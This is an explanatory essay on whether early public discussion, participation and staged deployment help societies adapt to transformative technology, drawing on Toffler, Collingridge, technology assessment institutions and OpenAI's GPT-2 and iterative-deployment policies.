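# Whether Early Public Engagement with Transformative Technology Helps Society Adapt

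## What early public engagement means, and what adapting requires

Early public engagement with a technology means telling people about it, consulting them on it or letting them use it while its effects on society are still largely unknown. In early December 2026, leading AI developers are calling for slower progress, and people disagree about whether the public should have access to those developers' strongest models at all. Supporters of early release expect people and institutions to learn from weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Opponents expect it to give criminals new tools and rival companies a reason to hurry.

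### Discussion, participation and deployment

Public engagement can mean three activities. Public discussion means informing people about a technology and debating it, whether or not they can use it yet. A newspaper series about an unreleased model is an example. Public participation is more organised and involves members of the public advising on or deciding a question about the technology, as when a city convenes a panel of residents on police use of face recognition. Public deployment means letting people outside the developer use a system, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2022. Internal deployment, in which a developer uses an unreleased model for its own work, is not public engagement.

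OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked for all three in a 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence, by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. It hoped for a "global conversation" about how to govern such systems and share their benefits, and it wanted "public consultation for major decisions". It also planned to release successively stronger systems so that it and society could learn from each, a policy known as iterative deployment. OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its release plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms. It attached no such condition to the conversation or the consultation.

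That difference makes sense because an argument for one of these activities need not support another. If people prepare better when they have warning, developers have a reason to publish what a model can do, even if they never release it. Holding the model back would lengthen the warning. If only wide use reveals a system's effects, developers have a reason to release it, but they can learn from millions of users without asking any of them whether release was right. If people who bear a risk deserve a say in it, that supports participation, but the participants may well vote against release.

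In practice, the activities affect one another. Releasing a system for people to try may start more discussion than any report about it, but it also carries risks of misuse that a report usually does not.

### Future shock

The hope that warning or gradual exposure will help rests on the view that change can do harm by coming too fast, whatever its content. The American writer Alvin Toffler gave this view its best-known form in "The Future as a Way of Life", a 1965 essay in *Horizon* magazine that introduced the term "future shock", modelled on "culture shock". In a later interview, which the website Afflictor reprints, he recalled arguing that change would accelerate and that its speed could disorient many people who had never left home, because their own culture would change around them. Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016) reproduces the essay's central image of an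 entire society, "including its weakest, least intelligent, and most traditional members", suddenly transported into a new world.

Five years later, Toffler turned the image into a theory in *Future Shock*. He defined future shock as the stress and disorientation that come from "too much change in too short a time". The sociologist William Ogburn had already traced social stress to "cultural lag", in which some parts of a society change faster than others. Toffler added a lag between how fast people's surroundings change and the limited speed at which people can respond. He proposed that each person has an "adaptive range" of stimulation, and that too little or too much novelty breaks down their ability to cope. He also thought future shock was worse than culture shock, because travellers can expect to go home, while people whose own society has changed can't return to the one they knew.

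Toffler cited Lennart Levi, a stress researcher in Stockholm, who had shown Swedish medical students film clips of murder and torture and found that the adrenalin in their urine rose by an average of 70 percent. In another of Levi's experiments, office workers produced more stress hormones while laughing at a comedy, which fitted Toffler's claim that pleasant change also strains the body. For the effects on the mind, Toffler relied on extreme cases, such as a soldier in Burma who fell asleep under machine-gun fire, survivors of tornadoes in Texas and Kansas, and travellers disoriented by a foreign culture. He found that all of them became confused and irritable, and eventually apathetic.

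None of these people was living through twenty years of new products and changing jobs. Toffler reasoned by analogy from battles and tornadoes to the slower upheaval of a whole society, and he had little else to rely on. He acknowledged that the field lacked even an adequate theory of adaptation, that there was less direct data on too much stimulation than on too little, and that his own account was "a first approximation". Yet in the same introduction he called future shock "a real sickness" from which growing numbers already suffered. The book is better read as a vivid diagnosis than as a tested theory.

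A short note filed under the initials JMC, *Future Shock* (1971), soon objected that technology had changed daily life much faster between 1890 and 1920 than in the thirty years before 1971. It argued that social, political and ideological change had sped up recently instead, and its 1974 copy attributed part of the stress to people wrongly believing that technology was its source. Later futurists have mostly thought Toffler too gloomy. *Future Shock Revisited* (APF Compass, 2015) judged people more adaptive and resilient than Toffler had forecast, though it granted that the case could be argued either way, and Dawson's *50 years later* reached much the same view. These judgments are also impressions. They count against the prediction of mass breakdown but leave open whether some faster change would overwhelm people.

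If the adaptive range exists, early contact with a new technology helps people adapt only when each step is small enough and the steps come far enough apart. A rapid series of releases could push people past their limit, even if the releases are meant to help them adjust gradually. Toffler's theory is a reason to care about pace, but it does not settle whether people should first meet a technology in debate, in the citizen assemblies he went on to propose, or in use.

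### The Collingridge dilemma

People who want to slow or redirect a technology also need to know what is wrong with it, and they tend to learn this late. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, made this the central problem of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) summarizes his argument that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early on, people can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so, and by the time they do, "control has become costly and slow".

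Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. Later generations could see the harm plainly but found it very hard to undo, partly because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one requires changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that politics adds to the difficulty, because once a technology is in use, groups form that have an interest in keeping it.

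Early discussion and early participation take place while much is still undecided, but the people taking part know little about the technology's effects. Early deployment supplies that knowledge because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* also points out, effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into their economic and social lives. Those same processes make the technology hard to change. A company that releases a model to learn about its effects therefore reduces its own freedom, and everyone else's, to act on what it learns.

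Collingridge did offer a way out of the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma much more readily than they engage with his work in depth. He thought prediction hopeless in a technology's early days and advised people to choose decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and put it right at little cost. For AI, this advice favours a model that people reach through the developer's servers over one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, because the developer can alter or withdraw a model on its own servers. Even so, withdrawal gets harder once businesses rely on the service.

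Croy objects that the advice still depends on prediction. Correctability costs money, and a developer cannot tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have judged how much to spend on monitoring it. Croy answers this objection by arguing that ignorance comes in degrees. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, and most technologies fall somewhere in between. This seems right, and it weakens the dilemma without removing it. How much a society can usefully do before a release depends on how much it can already foresee, which will differ from one danger to the next.

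### Adaptation and resilience

Checking whether a society adapts requires a tighter definition of "adapting" than Toffler's. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define it as adjusting society to reduce the expected harm from AI, taking as given which capabilities exist and how they spread. It consists of changes in institutions, defences and habits. They contrast it with measures that act on the AI itself, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who can use it. Climate policy has a similar distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

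Releasing a model spreads a capability, which is not itself adaptation under this definition. Anyone who says that release helps society adapt is claiming both that people will respond with defences they would not otherwise have built in time and that those defences will prevent more harm than the release adds. Withholding a model is not adaptation either, but it gives people time to adapt, which they may or may not use. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer opens a system in steps, to provide that time.

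Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting. They describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society assesses the risks, assesses possible responses, then implements the responses and measures whether they work. A country may have adapted to last year's fraud and still lack the institutions to notice next year's. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) uses the word differently. It distinguishes the capacity to cope with a shock in its immediate aftermath, through emergency services for example, from the capacity to adjust over the longer term. Bernardi and colleagues are mainly concerned with longer-term adjustment.

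Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. A criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. One employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into the company's files. He sells them to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses.

Assessing the risk means mapping that chain of events and finding out how likely each link is. Evaluators can gather some of the information before release by testing how well a model writes deceptive messages. Other information comes only afterwards, from usage records and companies' reports of attacks.

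The company can respond at different points in the chain. It can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' names and contact details. It can make an attempt less likely to succeed by training staff, installing tools that flag suspect messages, and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful theft, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones. Bernardi and colleagues call these avoidance, defence and remedy. They offer the measures as illustrations and do not claim that any of them works well. This step includes judging how well each measure works and how much it burdens legitimate users. Hiding contact details, for example, also frustrates customers.

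A well-informed society can still fail at implementation. Companies have to know about the threat, have the money and staff to respond, and in some cases coordinate across borders. Then somebody has to measure the result. If trained employees hand over their passwords as often as untrained ones, the company should change the training or drop it, and the cycle begins again.

Early engagement can help at several points in this cycle, some of which don't require a release. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, anticipated AI tools that find software vulnerabilities and invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattack before those tools had spread. Public discussion matters most for implementation, which often depends on ordinary people knowing what to guard against. Deployment adds evidence from real use and incidents that forecasts cannot fully replace.

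Measuring a whole country's resilience is much harder than measuring one company's training. Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological risks. They found several areas to strengthen but could not say whether the country was resilient enough, because they had no agreed standard of adequacy and no comparable scores for other countries.

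### The questions that divide the positions

People who want early engagement and people who fear it disagree on four questions. One is whether participation changes outcomes, or whether governments and developers listen to the public and then do what they had already planned. Another is whether release speeds up development. If one company's success pushes its rivals to move faster or take less care, which writers on AI call race dynamics, the release gives society less time to adapt than its defenders expected.

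People also disagree about whether society adapts once it has met a danger. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood, so knowledge alone does not guarantee adaptation. Even when people do learn, they may learn too late. What companies learn from phishing attacks made with one model helps them against the next only if they act on it before that model arrives and its dangers are similar enough for the old defences to work.

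## The case for public discussion before deployment

If societies tend to learn about a technology's dangers too late, one response is to start discussing it before its release. Supporters regard early discussion as the preparation with the least downside, since debating an unreleased system avoids most of the risks of releasing it. They expect discussion to help in four ways, though their case doesn't require all of them: by bringing in knowledge that experts lack, by giving institutions time, by changing designs while they are still easy to change, and by making decisions legitimate.

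### Four ways discussion could help

People outside a field often know things that its experts do not. Toffler wanted to ask dancers, furniture designers and parking attendants, who all work with space, how to rethink city traffic. He would have asked people who live near airports how to reduce noise. He expected most of their ideas to be absurd or impossible and wanted specialists to identify those. But he thought planners would never have considered the few workable ones.

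Outsiders may also ask different questions. In 2023, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, writing in The Conversation, gave the example of the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where scientists and policymakers discussed the future of recombinant DNA research, which moves genes from one organism to another, with almost no public involvement. The researchers think that wider participation would have put cost and access on the agenda, and that today's gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease might then have been affordable. The first claim is plausible, but it is harder to believe that a single meeting could have had that much effect on prices almost fifty years later.

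If outsiders supply missing knowledge, lay panels should raise questions that expert reports on the same technology left out, and some of those questions should later prove important. A panel that only repeats its expert briefings has not supplied any missing knowledge.

Early discussion also gives institutions more time to prepare. Legislatures, regulators and schools can take years to adapt, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that useful information exists well before a release. Reports on computing power and a register of large training runs can show where new capabilities are likely to appear. Later, a developer can publish a safety case, which assesses whether releasing the finished model would create unacceptable risks. Institutions that receive such warnings should have rules, budgets or defences ready sooner than similar institutions that don't.

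A warning also has to be specific enough to act on. In 2022, according to The Conversation, the Wisconsin group interviewed almost 2,200 researchers who had published on AI. Nine in ten predicted unintended consequences, and three in four did not think society was prepared. AI specialists already had a warning to give, but it was too general to help a school or a bank decide what to do.

The encouraging part of the Collingridge dilemma is that developers can still change a design easily before release, for instance by adding a log of everything the system does or leaving out a risky function. If early discussion improves design, early objections should change products more often than similar late ones, and an outsider should be able to trace particular changes to the discussion. A consultation, however thoughtful, fails to improve the design if the developer then ships the one it had already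 chosen.

The argument from legitimacy starts with the risks that a new technology can impose on people who never chose them. *Consensus conferences*, an Open University teaching text, makes the usual case that citizens should have a say in regulating technologies that affect society and that public money often helps develop. Many Americans seem to agree. In a 2020 survey by the Wisconsin group, 65 percent wanted the public to have a say in how society applies scientific research and technology, and fewer than one in ten mostly or very much trusted Congress or Facebook to look after society's interests in developing AI.

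These figures show that people want a say, but they don't show that having one would help people accept a decision they dislike. If it would, even people on the losing side should accept decisions more readily after a fair process, fewer decisions should be abandoned because of protest, and officials who ask for views and then ignore them should lose trust. Legitimacy also has a moral side that doesn't depend on any prediction. If people have a right to help decide which risks they face, they have it even when their involvement doesn't improve the outcome.

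Publishing information is enough to create lead time. The other three benefits also require a way for the public to reach decision-makers, and the institutions that grew out of this position differ mainly in how they provide it.

### Anticipatory democracy

Toffler's remedy for future shock, which he called "anticipatory democracy", was to let the public choose the direction of change. Bezold (2010), in *Anticipatory Democracy and Aspirational Futures*, quotes Toffler's simplest definition: "a process for combining citizen participation with future consciousness".

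Toffler was reacting against attempts to set national goals from the top. In 1960 President Eisenhower asked a commission to draw up goals for the United States. Its members included a general, a judge, industrialists and college presidents. Toffler thought its report had no effect on the public or on policy. President Nixon later gave a similar task to a small expert staff in the White House. Toffler thought such a staff could be useful, but he objected that the public still had no part in choosing the goals.

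Toffler proposed "social future assemblies" in every city and neighbourhood, with others for industries, unions, churches and students. Members would serve for short periods, as in jury service. Technical staff would tell them what each goal would cost and what they would have to give up for it. The assembly would then send its priorities to elected representatives, who would not have to follow them. Toffler also wanted people to be able to take part from home. In 1969, 50,000 high school students in three American cities watched teams on television act as the governments in an imaginary war in the Congo, and telephoned in their advice. He imagined similar games for millions of people.

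Toffler made two practical arguments for involving the public in setting goals. He thought that planners who set goals alone learn too slowly whether their plans are working, and that they need quicker feedback from the people affected as change speeds up. He also believed that modern societies had become so interdependent that small groups could disrupt them through strikes or sabotage, so leaders would struggle to achieve goals they had set without involving the people affected.

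He could not point to a working assembly. He admitted that no sure method existed for representing everyone equally, but trusted that people would find one. His question was also very broad. An official who learns what sort of city residents want in thirty years still has to decide whether to license a particular product this year. Governments instead built institutions that asked about one technology at a time.

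### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, mainly for its own benefit. Members had to rely largely on the government's own experts to judge its technical programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes Representative Chuck Mosher's complaint that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The office was to provide "early indications" of a technology's probable good and bad effects.

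A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, though the board or OTA's director could also start one. Staff then put together an advisory panel of experts and interested groups, hired contractors for parts of the analysis and held workshops. According to OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, nearly 5,000 outsiders took part in these panels and workshops each year. OTA wanted a range of views from each panel rather than agreement, and its staff kept responsibility for the conclusions. OTA's *The Assessment Process* describes how staff and outside experts formally reviewed each report before the director approved it and sent copies to the board. The report set out policy options for Congress but did not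 recommend one.

OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in this way. In 1995, as part of a wider effort to shrink the government, Congress stopped funding OTA. Representative Ron Packard, who led the subcommittee responsible, agreed that OTA had done a good job but said that other agencies could do the same work. Some members tried to save a smaller version inside the Congressional Research Service, with 140 jobs instead of 190 and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million. A Senate committee objected that the two bodies worked too differently, and the transfer never took place.

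Critics had also accused OTA of bias. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, praised OTA's independence and quality controls but alleged that some of its staff had set out to discredit President Reagan's planned missile shield. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director stood by OTA's report on the shield, although Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a former congressman, later said that OTA had simply found that the technology wouldn't work as its supporters claimed. Assessors who reach a clear conclusion on a contested project can expect such accusations whether or not they are biased.

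The criticism that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was too slow weakens the case for early assessment more. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that its reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Reports that late could not help members prepare for the vote. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University recalled that some took 18 months or more. OTA supplemented its long studies with briefings, memoranda and testimony, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some admirers found the full reports timely and useful for years.

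OTA also heard from few ordinary citizens. Richard Sclove, in a study for the Wilson Center, criticised it for never developing a way to include laypeople's informed views. He added that its apparent objectivity hid the value judgments involved in choosing what to study. One former staff member called the complaint about participation "outrageous". Another, Fred Wood, described participation as a bedrock principle of OTA, but he meant participation by representatives of organised groups. People outside these groups would have found it much harder to be heard.

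### The Danish consensus conference

European parliaments took up the American idea of technology assessment. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of European parliamentary assessment bodies, traces Germany's debate on the subject to the creation of OTA and records that the French parliament voted unanimously for its own office in 1983. Denmark went further and asked laypeople to assess technologies.

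The Danish Board of Technology developed its conference method in the late 1980s. The Danes started from the consensus development conference, which Americans had devised in 1977 for experts to assess medical technologies, and put lay citizens at the centre of it (Hendriks, 2005, *Lay Citizen Deliberations*).

- **Choosing the topic.** Each year the board asked members of parliament, organisations, businesses and citizens for ideas. Its governors picked 20 from well over 100 suggestions, and staff wrote a two-page report on each, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute's *The Danish Board of Technology*. The reference article *Consensus Conferences* adds that the process began several months before parliament had to deal with the issue.
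- **Recruiting the panel.** A planning committee made sure that the process was fair, and organisers recruited a small group of people with no special knowledge of the subject. The 1999 panel on genetically modified food had 14 members, and Participedia describes such panels as lay citizens whom the organisers selected by lot.
- **Preparing.** The members read an information pack and met for two weekends. With the help of a facilitator, they worked out the questions they wanted answered. Involve's *Consensus Conference*, a guide to the method, stresses that the citizens, not the organisers, define the key points of the debate.
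- **Questioning the witnesses.** At a public conference lasting several days, the panel heard experts, interested groups and policymakers and cross-examined them.
- **Writing the verdict.** The panel withdrew and wrote a document that all its members could accept. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the method, notes that the panel did not reach its consensus by majority vote or by negotiation. The members then presented their document to the press.

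An essay from the Context Institute describes a 1992 panel on genetic engineering in animal breeding. The panel judged it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new kinds of pet but ethical to use the same methods to develop a treatment for human cancer. Experts can say whether each is possible and how much the animals would suffer. But they have no special authority to decide that a cancer treatment justifies these methods and a new pet does not, because that is a judgment about values.

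This method avoids two of OTA's weaknesses. The organisers tied it to a date in the parliamentary calendar so that the verdict would be ready in time, and they let laypeople set the questions. A panel could not bind parliament, but newDemocracy Foundation's *Consensus Conferences* argues that politicians who wanted to depart from the panel's report then had to explain why.

That pressure depends on the public trusting a panel of about 14 people, which is a lot to expect. A group that small cannot represent a whole country, and after two weekends of study its members know more about the subject than their neighbours do. The newDemocracy Foundation acknowledges that the method relies on the wider public understanding how a panel differs from an opinion poll. Seeking a document that everyone can accept may also hide disagreements that parliament needed to hear about, a problem OTA avoided by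 not asking its panels to agree. The method still spread, and Health Canada counted about 30 citizens' panels in a dozen countries between 1987 and mid-1999, 18 of them hosted by the Danish board.

### Moving the discussion upstream

An assessor or a panel may not see a technology until scientists and companies have settled its basic design. Proponents of later schools of thought tried to involve other people sooner.

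In the Netherlands, Arie Rip, Johan Schot and others developed constructive technology assessment from the 1980s onwards. Assessors bring users, critics and other affected groups together with the designers while the designers are still working, instead of sending a report to parliament. This is the most direct attempt to change designs while changes are still easy to make, but it works only if designers let outsiders take part.

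In *See-through Science* (2004), a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos, James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis argued for starting earlier still, by moving public engagement "upstream" to the point where scientists and funders choose what to research. Britain had recently held a national debate on genetically modified crops, but only after companies had developed them, and much of the official discussion was about their safety. Wilsdon and Willis thought people should also be able to ask why anyone wanted a technology, who would control it and who would benefit. They saw nanotechnology, which was then new, as a chance to do better. The drawback of engaging people this early is that they have less to examine.

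David Guston of Arizona State University dealt with that drawback by giving up on prediction. His "anticipatory governance" means building a capacity throughout society to manage new technologies while that is still possible. It combines three activities, which he calls foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means working through several plausible futures instead of planning for only one. Engagement involves the public. Integration has social scientists and ethicists work alongside laboratory researchers, so that questions about society come up during everyday research decisions and not only in a final report.

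In *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten asked researchers and funders to anticipate effects, examine their own assumptions, include other people and respond to what they learn. Responding matters most, because without it the other three don't change the research. Their main case was SPICE, a British geoengineering project whose scientists planned to pump water up a hose to a tethered balloon, as a first test of equipment that might help to cool the climate. Before the test could go ahead, an independent panel had to consider whether the team had met five criteria, one of which concerned how it would find out what the public thought. Public funders could impose that condition because they were paying for the research, but a private company that pays for its own work has no outside funder to impose one.

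### The argument applied to AI

Looking ahead is most worthwhile when a technology is advancing quickly, can move from the laboratory to wide use in a short time, could turn out very well or very badly, and can still be influenced. Work in AI ethics from 2025 argues that AI meets all four conditions.

The speed of adoption is the most disputed of these. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventions often take a long time to become widely used products. If so, society has more time to wait and see. The reply is that software companies already have billions of users and can give all of them a new AI model through an update. The research behind Google's search engine took around five years to reach hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, new research on predicting which links people would click could reach 700 million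 Facebook users within months.

Both sides can be right, because people can receive an update long before they reorganise their work around it. A hospital may need years to change how it treats patients with AI, while a fraudster can use a new model the day it arrives. Advance warning is therefore most useful for harms that one person can cause with a new tool.

AI also seems easier to influence than some earlier technologies. An ethicist could advise a government on whether to allow human cloning but could do little about how cloning worked. AI developers decide how their systems behave, and outsiders can propose both safeguards and better things to build. For example, researchers who warned about discrimination showed that automated decisions about people would disadvantage minorities if companies were careless, offered ways to reduce the bias, and opposed systems that nobody could fix.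 The harm has been smaller than much of their literature led readers to fear, and supporters of early engagement credit the warnings.

That is encouraging but not conclusive. The harm might also have been smaller because the fears were exaggerated, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. Some of the most influential work also came after release. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) found errors by testing face-analysis products that were already on the market. The example is better evidence for acting before a technology is widespread than for acting before its release.

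Some who accept this case want to bring back technology assessment. OTA would be unusually easy to revive, since Congress never repealed the law that created it and would only need to fund it and appoint its governing and advisory bodies again. In 2019 the House of Representatives voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* argues for its return because science has advanced much faster over half a century than Congress's understanding of it.

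Others would build on existing institutions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. For the pilot, on using biometrics such as fingerprints at the border, it consulted 35 outside experts about the technology and its effects on privacy. In 2019 it announced plans to expand its science and technology office from 49 analysts to 140. Another congressionally commissioned study recommended strengthening that office and the Congressional Research Service, and adding a science adviser for Congress. Europe's older tradition of technology assessment already includes work on AI. An OECD list of case studies includes one on "value-directed AI" from the Rathenau Instituut in the Netherlands.

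A revived OTA would mainly provide early expert analysis, and it would give the public little say unless Congress also changed how the office worked. It would also need to be quicker, since an 18-month study of a particular AI model could easily describe a product that its developer had already replaced. Assessors could avoid this by studying a type of capability that many successive models will share, such as finding flaws in software.

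### Speculation about systems nobody has seen

All these proposals ask people to discuss something that does not yet exist or that they cannot yet use. Critics say such discussion is mostly guesswork and does harm. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained that writers on nanotechnology suppose an invention might become possible and, a few lines later, treat it as a problem that needs solving now. Critics also say that people who debate enormously powerful future AI systems lend credibility to the companies' advertising, draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, and think so much about the worst outcomes that they have no advice for any others.

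The critics can cite many past predictions. Writers warned that the internet would shut everyone inside political echo chambers, that targeted advertising would let companies control what people did, and that AI-generated content would wreck democracy. The internet's effect on echo chambers turned out to be more complicated, and research has found that the effects of targeted advertising are modest at most. Many of these writers made the same mistake of assuming that a technology would do whatever it could do, regardless of laws, habits and users' choices.

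Defenders of foresight reply that people can avoid this mistake by keeping within a "technological horizon", the range of futures they can reasonably understand from what they know about current AI and institutions. Within that range, they argue, people should ask which features of a plausible system would make particular harms or benefits more likely if it arrived in a world much like the present one, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out.

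AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf with little supervision, are an example. They might remain unreliable for years, come to use a computer as well as a competent person, or become far better than people at everything. A few large companies control the platforms on which agents would work, so agents that act for millions of people through those platforms would tend to give the companies more power. An assessor can identify this specific hazard, and a legislature or a designer can address it, without knowing how good agents will become.

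This answers the charge of hype fairly well, because a conditional claim does not predict that the technology will arrive. Whether discussing future risks takes attention from present harms is an empirical question. A government with a limited budget still cannot prepare for every hazard on a long list. It has to rank them, which requires some idea of how likely each one is, so the method mostly postpones prediction rather than removing the need for it.

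It is also hard to know how far ahead people can usefully predict. People can reasonably try to anticipate AI that would transform every part of society if that AI will resemble today's systems and arrive before the rest of the world changes much. Some philosophers think both conditions hold, because the same companies will probably build it with similar methods. But both could fail if AI systems begin recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a more capable successor. The people who most want early preparation often expect this to happen.

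People can do some useful work without a forecast. They can hold companies to their own stated plans, for instance by asking a developer that says it is building safe superintelligence how the public would keep control of it. They can identify which laws and institutions assume that every participant is human, so that legislators know where to look first. They can also ask governments to collect better evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that governments will neglect some risks if they demand strong proof of a danger before they act. They therefore argue that early regulation should aim to make companies and researchers produce the evidence.

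The objection is much weaker when a system exists but its developer has not released it. Evaluators can then test the system, and the developer can publish their findings, so the public can discuss test results rather than just a scenario, even if nobody yet knows how people will use the system.

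## The case for releasing AI early and in small steps

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, its policy of releasing successively stronger systems, starts from the fact that evaluators can test an unreleased model's abilities but can't find out how millions of people will use it.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI set out the case in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, its 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It did not number its premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

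1. Powerful AI could do so much good that stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable.
2. People adjust more easily to a gradual change than to a sudden one. They need time to understand AI systems, try them out, adapt the economy and pass regulation.
3. Developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn by planning "in a vacuum". Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far.
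4. People should work out what they want from AI while the stakes are still fairly low, so that they don't have to get everything right at the first attempt.
5. What people learn from weaker systems will help them to handle stronger ones.

If all five are true, developers should release a series of increasingly powerful systems instead of building a very powerful one in private and releasing it all at once. OpenAI stated the first four more or less openly and assumed the fifth.

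There is good evidence that developers learn something from how people use their models. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described how it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A laboratory test might have shown that the models could help a hacker, but not which groups would use them or what they would ask for. OpenAI could detect and disrupt these hackers only because they were using models on its servers rather than downloaded copies.

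The premise about gradual change supports a slow pace at least as well as it supports release. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that someone who took the premise seriously would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February, and it planned to announce GPT-4 within months. OpenAI partly concedes the point in its statement, which says that developers may have to slow down together at critical moments, if only to give society enough time to adapt, but it leaves any such slowdown for later.

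In the statement, OpenAI promised to change course if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but it did not explain how anyone would measure that balance or who besides OpenAI would decide that it had shifted. The promise's mention of "an unsafe race" is especially awkward, because a company in a race has the most to lose by changing course.

### A continuous path to AGI

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI contrasted two views of how AGI might arrive. On the "discontinuous" view, AI systems solve toy problems until one of them suddenly transforms the world. Developers learn little from the early systems and can only rehearse by treating current systems more cautiously than their abilities seem to warrant. On the "continuous" view, the first AGI is one in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning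 from the current one. OpenAI wrote that it had moved from the discontinuous view to the continuous one, and that on the continuous view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Even if progress is smooth over many years, the steps between releases may be large. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised this problem in Nolan's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025). He thought iterative deployment worked best when a developer released models very often, with small changes each time, and he was not convinced that the changes between OpenAI's models would be that small.

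The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that progress had been smooth. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he agreed that releasing the models of the time, with proper precautions, did more good than harm. But he thought several OpenAI systems, from GPT-3 to the reasoning model o1, had made new kinds of use possible quite abruptly. He expected more important jumps to come, in which existing safety methods might stop working just as their failure became more dangerous. He therefore thought iterative deployment was a good policy only if developers also used it to find out when to stop.

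### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's example of the old, overcautious approach was GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019. The company had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, and about half of its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

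OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. It therefore released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. The company acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model anyway, and it wasn't sure its decision was right. It called the decision an experiment and hoped to give the field more time to discuss the implications of such systems.

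Many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a fast.ai post, made a case for releasing the full model, which its author felt had received too little careful thought. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI researchers could not keep making progress unless they considered how people might misuse their models.

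In May 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger ones privately with partners in AI and security. It called this approach "staged release" and said the time between releases let people study each model and judge the effects of releasing it.

The third version, with 774 million parameters, followed in August. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. Software that detected machine-written text was right a little over 90 percent of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9 percent.

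OpenAI released the full model in November. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But readers in another Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 for the version already public. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted it could not know about every threat.

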